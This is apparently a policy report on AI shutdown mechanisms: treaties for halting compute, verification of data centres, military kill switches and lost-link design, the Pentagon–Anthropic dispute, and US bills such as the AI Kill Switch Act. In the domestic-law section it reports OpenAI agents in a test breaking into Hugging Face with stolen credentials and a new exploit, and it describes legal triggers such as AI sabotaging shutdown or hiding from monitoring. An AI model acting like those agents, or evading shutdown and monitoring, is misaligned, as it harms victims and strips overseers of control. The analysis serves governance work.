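When only two states hold a joint switch, they can either let each state stop the system alone, which gives each a direct switch, or require both to agree, which gives the owner a veto. A third holder could break ties, as in proposals for shared signing of chip licences, but the owner would then have to trust that holder.

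A joint switch might be more useful for preventing restarts. The owner could stop its system alone but need the rival's agreement to start it again, which would reassure the rival without letting it shut the system down. But an owner who feared the rival would never agree to a restart might not stop its system at all. The states could reduce this fear by making the lock expire after, say, 30 days unless both renewed it.

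Verified self-shutdown requires the smallest concession from the owner, because the rival never controls anything. But it depends more than any other option on the owner's willingness to shut the system down, so it is suited to an accident that frightens both governments and nearly useless against an attack that one of them ordered.

### MIRI's off-switch and treaty

Researchers at MIRI have developed the idea of verified self-shutdown furthest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let the world halt dangerous AI development if governments decided to. Using them would be a "Halt", which might last for decades. States would prepare in advance to stop together, and the Off Switch would not give one state the power to shut down another's AI.

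MIRI's researchers judge the risk of war to be low under this plan, but high if states threaten to sabotage each other or if the United States races to control AI alone. They also call the plan difficult to carry out and incomplete as a strategy.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have applied to it. The treaty would also restrict research that could make smaller training runs dangerous.

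To enforce the limits, the treaty would require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored building. A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years, to reach the banned level. A group of 1,600 chips would need about two weeks.

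Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that the political will for it is lacking. They consider it worthwhile because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A government that shares this view belongs in the last row of the earlier table, where fear of an emergency outweighs distrust.

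The treaty is mainly meant to prevent more powerful AI, so it would do much less about AI that states already have. Sixteen chips are enough to run many trained models, including ones that can help with hacking, and a drone needs only one small computer. The draft also relies on pressure against countries that don't join, from sanctions to disrupting their projects, so the threat of sabotage would remain.

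### Checking that a rival has stopped

Verified self-shutdown depends on reliable verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how verified shutdown could work in a data centre that both sides know about. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras would monitor the chips, and instruments would measure the building's power use and network traffic. If doubts remained, the operator would switch off the hardware and the inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. As a last resort, the operator could cut power to the whole site from a single point.

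Verifying that chips are off is easier than verifying what they are doing. A hall of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts when working. If the reading falls almost to zero and the cameras show nobody connecting another supply, inspectors can be fairly sure that the chips have stopped. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to tell kinds of work apart by power use if a state was trying to cheat. A partial shutdown would therefore be harder to check than a complete one, although it would do less harm to hospitals and businesses that share the site.

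For partial limits, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the owner keep a record of its chips' work and that inspectors rerun a sample of it. The reruns would take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, a condition Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but most of the more technical methods need years of development.

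Hidden sites are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment, and that smaller ones soon become hard to tell from other buildings.

| Size in H100 chips | Power | What an outside observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
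| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above that size but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the table assumes that nobody is hiding data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

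Tracking the chips provides an independent check. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to roughly a million, which would still be enough to fill 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. This uncertainty matters less for a huge training project than for a hacking operation, which could run a finished model on 100 chips in a container.

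### Military sites

Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the United States and China would check each other, and they leave out objections based on sovereignty. Those objections are strongest at military sites. An inspector who enters a military data centre to confirm that one AI system is off may also learn what else the building is used for and see the cooling and power connections that a saboteur would target. The host could keep inspectors outside and let them read a sealed meter on the power line, but the inspectors would then have to trust that there was no generator inside the fence.

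Weapons are even harder to inspect than buildings. Inspectors could count the drones in a hangar, seal their battery compartments and return a week later to check the seals. Intact seals would show that those drones hadn't flown, but inspectors would learn nothing about any drones kept elsewhere.

Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that a human makes the decisions, which would be even harder to verify. The same drone can require a pilot to confirm each target or choose targets itself, and its owner could change this in software after the inspectors leave. Independent experts still disagree about how far humans control Ukraine's Hornet drones, even though these have flown in combat, and two rivals watching each other in peacetime would have less evidence.

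### What nuclear arms control shows

Nuclear agreements show that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20, which looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons their different warheads gave off. Each side also destroyed its own banned missiles while the other's inspectors watched, which is close to verified self-shutdown.

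The resemblance ends after the inspectors leave, because a state needs months or years to replace a destroyed missile but can restart a stopped AI system from a copy saved in another building. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that neutron counts are physical measurements that any trained expert can check, while no comparable test can show in advance what harm an AI system might do. They add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

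Nuclear arms control provides no precedent for giving a rival a kill switch. The treaties limited the number of weapons or abolished whole types, but none let one side disable the other's remaining weapons. The limits were tolerable because each state kept enough weapons to deter an attack. A switch that let a rival disable a whole force whenever it chose would remove that deterrent.

Even successful limits can lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits. The incident channel is one example. The United States and China could also tell each other what their uncrewed aircraft and ships do when they lose their signal, so that neither mistakes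 this behaviour for the start of an attack.

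## Shutdown in a state's own armed forces

Even a government that would never give a rival a kill switch for its AI systems wants one for its own weapons. The government can find and reach those weapons more easily than a rival can, but the switch has to work during a war, when an enemy is jamming the radio links and would trigger the switch if it could.

### What an army wants from its switch

The most obvious use of a kill switch is to stop a mistake, such as a drone heading for the wrong building. Commanders also want their orders to apply after launch, so that a ceasefire at noon covers a drone that took off at eleven. An army may also want a machine to disable itself before the enemy can capture it and study its software. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that looked almost undamaged. Iranian officials claimed to have taken control of it in flight,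 while American officials blamed a malfunction.

Engineers can design a kill switch to stop a weapon either when it receives a shutdown order or when it loses contact with its operator. An enemy can keep the first kind of weapon running by jamming the order, but the same jamming will stop the second kind. Encryption makes shutdown orders hard to forge but doesn't prevent jamming.

The switch can also go off by mistake. Suppose a drone develops a dangerous fault on one mission in 10,000. A monitor on board detects 99% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal missions. Over 10,000 missions, it will stop about one faulty drone and 100 sound ones. An army might accept that for surveillance drones, which can fly again the next day, but not for a battery that protects a city from missiles. Crews would also learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always wrong.

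### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, refers several times to stopping a weapon.

| Wording | What it applies to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Who has to notice the behaviour, and how fast the stop must work |
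| "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" | The operator's controls | Whether the operator can still reach the weapon after launch |
| "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement" | A weapon that can't finish within the time and area its commander intended | Mistakes made inside that time and area |
| "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" | Operator-supervised autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons without a supervisor |

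The rule on time and area is the most useful one under jamming because the weapon can apply it without receiving a signal. A drone with a clock can stop attacking after 20 minutes even if the enemy jams its radio. A limit on area is less dependable if the drone relies on satellite navigation, since spoofing could make its software place it inside the permitted zone after it has left.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced a similar idea. In 2023, a group of government experts agreed by consensus that states should, where necessary, limit the targets of such weapons and the duration, area and scale of their use. The group's report isn't binding. The group then began work on elements of a possible treaty, with a deadline in 2026.

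War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, points out that Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Most new ones need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks don't need this approval, provided they target only equipment, not people.

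It is unclear whether officials could approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. Only supervised weapons must let an operator end an attack in progress. The broader requirement to be able to deactivate "deployed systems" might apply to each weapon in flight, or only to a type of weapon in service, which an army could deactivate by not launching any more. The second reading would permit a drone that ignores all orders once launched.

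The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed machines, so it doesn't require an off-switch for a military hacking agent or a surveillance drone, though other rules may cover them. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, which is a weaker standard than the lowest possible risk.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version of *DoDD 3000.09*, which the 2023 version replaced, already called for procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon. It also explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed machines from choosing new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version leaves that rule out. The practical difference may be small, because the directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

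### The revision due in 2026

President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version, but it may have finished one without publishing it. In April, it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without publishing the revision, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

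The April doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. This can be consistent with the doctrine, which describes future systems rather than current ones.

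The change would make the off-switch much more important. A weapon that needs permission to fire will not attack if its operator is distracted, dead or out of contact. Under monitoring, the attack goes ahead unless the operator intervenes, so jamming removes the human's only means of control. That arrangement would be hard to reconcile with Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

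### Continue, wait, return or self-destruct

If the link fails, the weapon falls back on its lost-link behaviour. The next table compares four choices for three kinds of system.

| Behaviour | Unarmed surveillance drone | Attacking drone | Missile-defence battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Finishes its task, but may stray into civilian air traffic | May hit a target that is no longer legitimate | Keeps protecting people, but may fire at friendly aircraft |
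| Wait | Circles until the link returns or fuel runs low | Circles with a live warhead and is easy to shoot down | Holds its fire while a missile arrives |
| Return | Saves the aircraft, but lets a jammer end the mission | Brings a live warhead home and may reveal the launch site | Impossible for the battery, though another one might take over |
| Self-destruct | Protects secrets, but wastes the aircraft and may injure people below | Prevents capture, but may kill people below | Destroys the defence during an attack |

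Returning is usually the safest choice for the surveillance drone, because losing an hour of pictures rarely kills anyone directly. Returning is riskier for the attacking drone and impossible for the battery. If every system continued, the battery would go on protecting the city, but nobody could call off the attacking drone. Waiting suits a surveillance drone with plenty of fuel but could be fatal for a battery with a missile on the way. If systems self-destructed, an enemy could destroy a whole fleet with a jammer.

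The best response to lost contact can also change during a flight. An attacking drone could return if it loses contact before the operator has confirmed a target, and continue the attack if it loses contact afterwards. A human would still confirm the target, but once contact was lost, a commander could not cancel the attack if children walked into the targeted building.

A design also has to specify how long a link must be silent before it counts as lost. Suppose a drone's radio cuts out 20 times in a flight, for ten seconds on average, and the lengths of the interruptions follow an exponential distribution, so long ones are much rarer than short ones. The chance that an interruption lasts longer than T seconds is then e^(−T/10).

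| Silence before the drone reacts | False triggers per flight | Distance flown meanwhile at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7.4 | 280 metres |
| 30 seconds | 1.0 | 830 metres |
| 60 seconds | 0.05 | 1.7 km |

A surveillance drone could use the 60-second setting and almost never turn back without good reason. For an attacking drone, even a 30-second timer may be too long. The Ukrainian target-lock drone described earlier covers its last 500 metres in about 18 seconds, so it would hit its target before the timer ran out.

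ARI, an American AI policy group, argues that a machine's ability to operate without communications is a reason both for and against autonomy, because nobody can correct the machine while it is cut off. The US military has to take this problem seriously because, as War on the Rocks notes, it is preparing for a possible conflict in the Indo-Pacific in which communications would be unreliable.

### One minute to decide

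In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an enemy missile that homes in on radars, and the battery had received no reply to its electronic request for identification.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British board of inquiry. They lacked some of their communications equipment, so they did not have a full picture of friendly aircraft in the area. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

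The crew could have prevented the deaths by doing nothing, so a separate off-switch would have added little. They lacked a reason to doubt the computer. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, with less attention to false alarms. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software.

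A rule that a battery must hold its fire when its communications are incomplete would probably have saved the Tornado. But if the software had been right that the object was a missile, the Patriot crew could have died under the same rule. The two errors are equally hard to undo, so making the battery more likely to stop does not necessarily make it safer.

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. The proposal would let commanders waive the rule and would exempt defensive systems that need to react quickly. A Patriot might well fall under the exemption. Even if it didn't, the crew in 2003 would have met the requirement, since they had about a minute to decide, and they still made the wrong decision. The rule could prevent the most hurried approvals, but it would not give an operator better information.

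In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects to the common phrase "human in the loop" because it sets no minimum standard for the human's involvement. The Patriot case supports this objection, because a human made the final decision to fire at the Tornado but had little basis for overruling the machine.

Newer software may make such decisions harder. ARI notes that systems like the Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why they failed. Machine-learning systems learn their rules from data and can give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. If the error looks like an ordinary result, an operator will not use the switch, even with plenty of time to do so.

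### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An army also has to worry about kill switches that someone else controls. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later fell out over how the military could use Claude. According to The Vanguard USA's account of Anthropic's court petition, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

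Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Pentagon officials also cited reliability in their reply, arguing that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. The court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic had built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept the two restrictions.

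On 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent notices designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, a much broader restriction than ending one contract.

The lawsuits that followed depended partly on what Anthropic could do to a model after the military had begun to rely on it. A company in Anthropic's position might have several powers, which take effect at different times.

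| Company's power | When the military feels it | How the military can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Contract ban on a use | When the company learns of a breach and objects | Read the terms |
| Refusals built into the model | When somebody makes the request | Test the model on similar requests |
| Changes in a new version | When the new version replaces the old | Test it first, if the military controls the update |
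| Cutting off a model on the company's servers | Within minutes | Keep a substitute |

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under one law, which is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage government systems. She found that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for criticising it. She saw no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

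On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. That law is broader and covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, whatever its motive.

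Under Katsas's reasoning, built-in refusals and future changes to the model were enough to pose a supply chain risk, whether or not Anthropic had a remote off-switch or had threatened to use one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon's practical concern is reasonable, because a model that refuses a request mid-operation can do as much harm as one that has gone offline, and tests can't cover every request. But Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly, so the department could have planned around them or bought another model. Blacklisting the company is harder to justify by reliability alone, especially since Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of it. The appeals court, however, rejected the claim of retaliation and attributed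 the exclusion to the failed contract talks.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also says the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the law required. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

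The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

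### Should the government hold the switch?

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* proposes that before the military deploys mission-critical AI, the government should have the contractual and technical power to stop it, freeze an approved version and return to an earlier one. That power should also let the government continue essential operations if its relationship with the supplier breaks down.

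Stopping is the easiest of these, since any customer can disconnect software it no longer wants. Most of the proposal is about preventing anyone else from stopping or changing the software. The June 2026 memorandum also tells agencies to prevent suppliers from degrading or modifying a system in service without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to the government. Agencies may use contracts for this, but a contract alone would not keep a hosted model running during a battle.

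Directive 3000.09 provides some support for the proposal. It requires tests after software changes to confirm that safety features still work, which would be pointless if a supplier could change the model again the next day. Before a newly reviewed autonomous weapon enters service, officials must also check that somebody can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If only the supplier can do that, the military depends on the supplier's cooperation in an emergency.

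However, the government would need its own copy of the weights, and computers to run them, to freeze a hosted model. The developer has good reason to resist handing over the weights, since a thief might copy them from a military network. The government could reduce this risk by keeping its copy on an isolated network, though this would slow updates.

Freezing software also preserves its faults. An enemy who finds a way to fool the approved version can keep using that method until the military installs a repair. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. If an error was introduced in version 3, going back from version 5 to version 4 won't remove it. The older model may also not work with newer sensors or radios. The military would have to keep several earlier versions tested and ready, which requires money and skilled staff.

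Another objection is that if the government alone controls the software, a supplier can no longer refuse an unlawful order or use technical limits to prevent mass surveillance. Supporters of government control can answer that elected officials and courts should set those limits, since voters can't remove a company's executives. That answer is weaker when the government's rules are secret or permissive. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

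Companies also have a financial reason to yield to the government. The memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A supplier that wants to keep its contracts may hesitate to report a dangerous fault if doing so would interrupt a mission.

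A contract could separate the power to stop a weapon's software from the power to change it. The military could stop or freeze the software on its own, while a new version would need both the supplier's work and the military's approval. The supplier would have to report faults and would have a protected way to recommend a shutdown. This would prevent the supplier from changing a weapon in service without the military's knowledge, but the military could still ignore the supplier's warnings and keep a faulty system running.

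## What domestic shutdown laws can reach

A commander can recall a drone by giving an order, but a civilian government needs a law that authorizes it to order a private company to stop its AI model. The United States has no law written for that purpose, so the Commerce Department used export rules instead in June 2026. Members of Congress and California's governor have since proposed new laws, citing a breach in July 2026.

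### The Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computers. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Anadolu Agency, the models used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They were still pursuing the test's narrow objective when they attacked Hugging Face.

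OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the intrusion, which Hugging Face had disclosed about a week earlier. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the breach and the June order. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the breach better explains the attention the bill received than its contents.

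### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover only very large systems and companies. The system must have been developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

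At an illustrative price of $3 for an hour on one H100 chip, $100 million buys about 33 million hours. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the threshold is

33,000,000 × 3,600 × 5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations,

about 15 times what DeepSeek's R1 took. A model like R1 would be exempt, however good it was at hacking. And because the threshold is a sum of money, it would rise to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations if the price of computing halved. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could correct for this, since the bill tells it to update the definitions within 90 days of the law passing and every year afterwards.

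Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. DHS could order them to use these powers after any of four kinds of incident.

| Incident | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down | None |
| The system conceals an ability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown controls | None |
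| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |
| The system does something unintended that causes deaths or economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million |

The incident must already have happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws. DHS could not order a shutdown merely because it expected an incident, although the sponsors describe the bill as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill does tell DHS to consider requiring companies to be ready to act on a credible risk.

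An order would have to be proportionate. DHS could tell a company to slow the model down, disable one of its abilities, suspend it or shut it down. The bill also mentions moving users to a backup or an earlier version, which would matter to a hospital that relied on the model. The homeland security secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would then carry out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency notes that DHS would get no direct access to its servers.

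The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had obeyed. DHS would then check by audit, inspection or other means, which would provide the proof of shutdown that Perez found missing from European law.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not say when an order ends.

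Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company with the minimum revenue from the technology, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year of that revenue. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the higher fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, so it could afford to resist for a while. DHS could impose either fine only after a hearing, but the attorney general could also sue for a court order.

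One clause weakens the duty to keep a working switch by excusing violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore escape a fine by repairing it afterwards. Regular tests would reveal such defects earlier, but the bill does not require them.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists at least 11 cosponsors by early October, two of them Republicans. Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it fails, he can reintroduce it under better conditions. Democrats won both chambers in November, as Lau and colleagues report, and Lieu is about to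 join the House leadership. President Trump could still veto it.

### Whether the bill would have covered the breach

The sponsors' claim that the bill deals with the Hugging Face breach is doubtful. A covered company must offer "such technology" to others and have earned $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a single model, OpenAI's unreleased model fails both tests. Anthropic's Fable 5 would have failed the revenue test because it came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. This reading would exempt every new model during the months when people know least about its faults, so officials would probably count a company's models together. OpenAI would then be covered, along with its unreleased models.

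The exclusion of tests is harder to get around. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, and Anadolu Agency also doubts that the breach would have activated the law. DHS could argue that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still running and that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define. OpenAI could add that the models were pursuing the goal it had set, though by means it had not intended.

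DHS probably has the better argument, since an attack on another company's servers is not a test that company agreed to. But officials who must act within hours should not have to settle this first. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends as soon as a system reaches computers outside the test.

Even with clearer wording, an order would have done little in July. DHS would not have known which company to order until OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, and by then OpenAI wanted to stop them without being ordered to.

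The reporting rule might be more useful. It would give companies 15 days to tell DHS about an incident. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Australia. But that agent was also part of an internal test, and the bill would not require anyone to warn the victim.

### Other proposals

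Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Kennedy tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, which one objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exempt most such software, but shutting down a covered model would also stop any software that ran on it.

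The Frontier Act, another House bill, comes closer to covering unreleased models. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before an incident or a model's release.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September telling state agencies to report by 16 November on whether the state could require an AI kill switch, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order did not impose one itself. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

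The resulting recommendations would let state officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger passed. A company would have to obey at once but could ask a court to suspend the order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to show they can shut down their models and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

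California's plan would therefore cover two situations that H.R. 9917 handles badly: a danger that has not yet caused an incident and an untested switch. But the plan is not law. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that on 23 November Newsom asked legislators to pass it before he leaves office. Even if they do, Congress could override parts of it. The Frontier Act as introduced would bar states from adding some duties for AI developers, though one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping more protective state laws.

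Once the European Union's AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, makers will have to design those systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies it. It would apply, however, to a military surveillance system that a border police force borrowed.

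| Measure | Who decides to stop the system | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After an incident outside testing | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | When the company chooses | Blocked in the Senate |
| Frontier Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House |
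| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Awaiting legislation |
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing a high-risk system | During use | Law, but the high-risk rules are not yet in force |

### Six cases

H.R. 9917 can fail either because it does not apply to a system or because it applies to a company that cannot stop the system.

| Case | Does the bill apply? | Could an order work? |
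|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on its developer's servers | Yes, above the thresholds and after an incident | Yes, probably within hours |
| Unreleased model in an internal test | Unclear | Yes, once someone identifies the model |
| Model on a classified military network | Perhaps to the supplier, but not to the armed forces | Only if the supplier can reach the model |
| Domestic model used by a foreign army | To the company, but ordinary military use is not an incident | Yes on the company's servers, no if the army has a copy |
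| Open-weight model abroad | Probably not | No |
| Rival state's cyber agent on its own computers | No | No |

The commercial model is the easiest case. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours in June, so a company can obey such an order quickly. It is less clear whether DHS could give the order if people were misusing a model that worked as designed. When the GTG-1002 spies used Claude to break into government agencies, Claude did what its users asked. DHS might argue that Anthropic was both the developer and the operator, and the spies were only users, so neither the developer nor the operator intended the break-ins. But by that reasoning, almost any crime committed with a large model would count as a loss of control. The bill separately requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that break the law, which is a better response to spying than shutting down the model.

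An unreleased model is technically easy to stop, because it runs on its developer's own computers and has no customers. The obstacles are the wording of the bill, which Congress can fix, and the time it takes to notice that something is wrong.

H.R. 9917 has no military exclusion like the EU's, but it covers only companies that earn money from AI, which leaves out the Pentagon. The bill might cover a supplier that sells the Pentagon access to a model, but the supplier cannot switch off a copy that the military runs itself on an isolated network. The bill would also conflict with the June presidential memorandum against letting companies disable AI that national security agencies depend on. In practice, the armed forces and the president would decide whether to stop such a model. The AI INSIGHT Act, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*,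 would help agencies shut off AI agents, but only on their own civilian networks.

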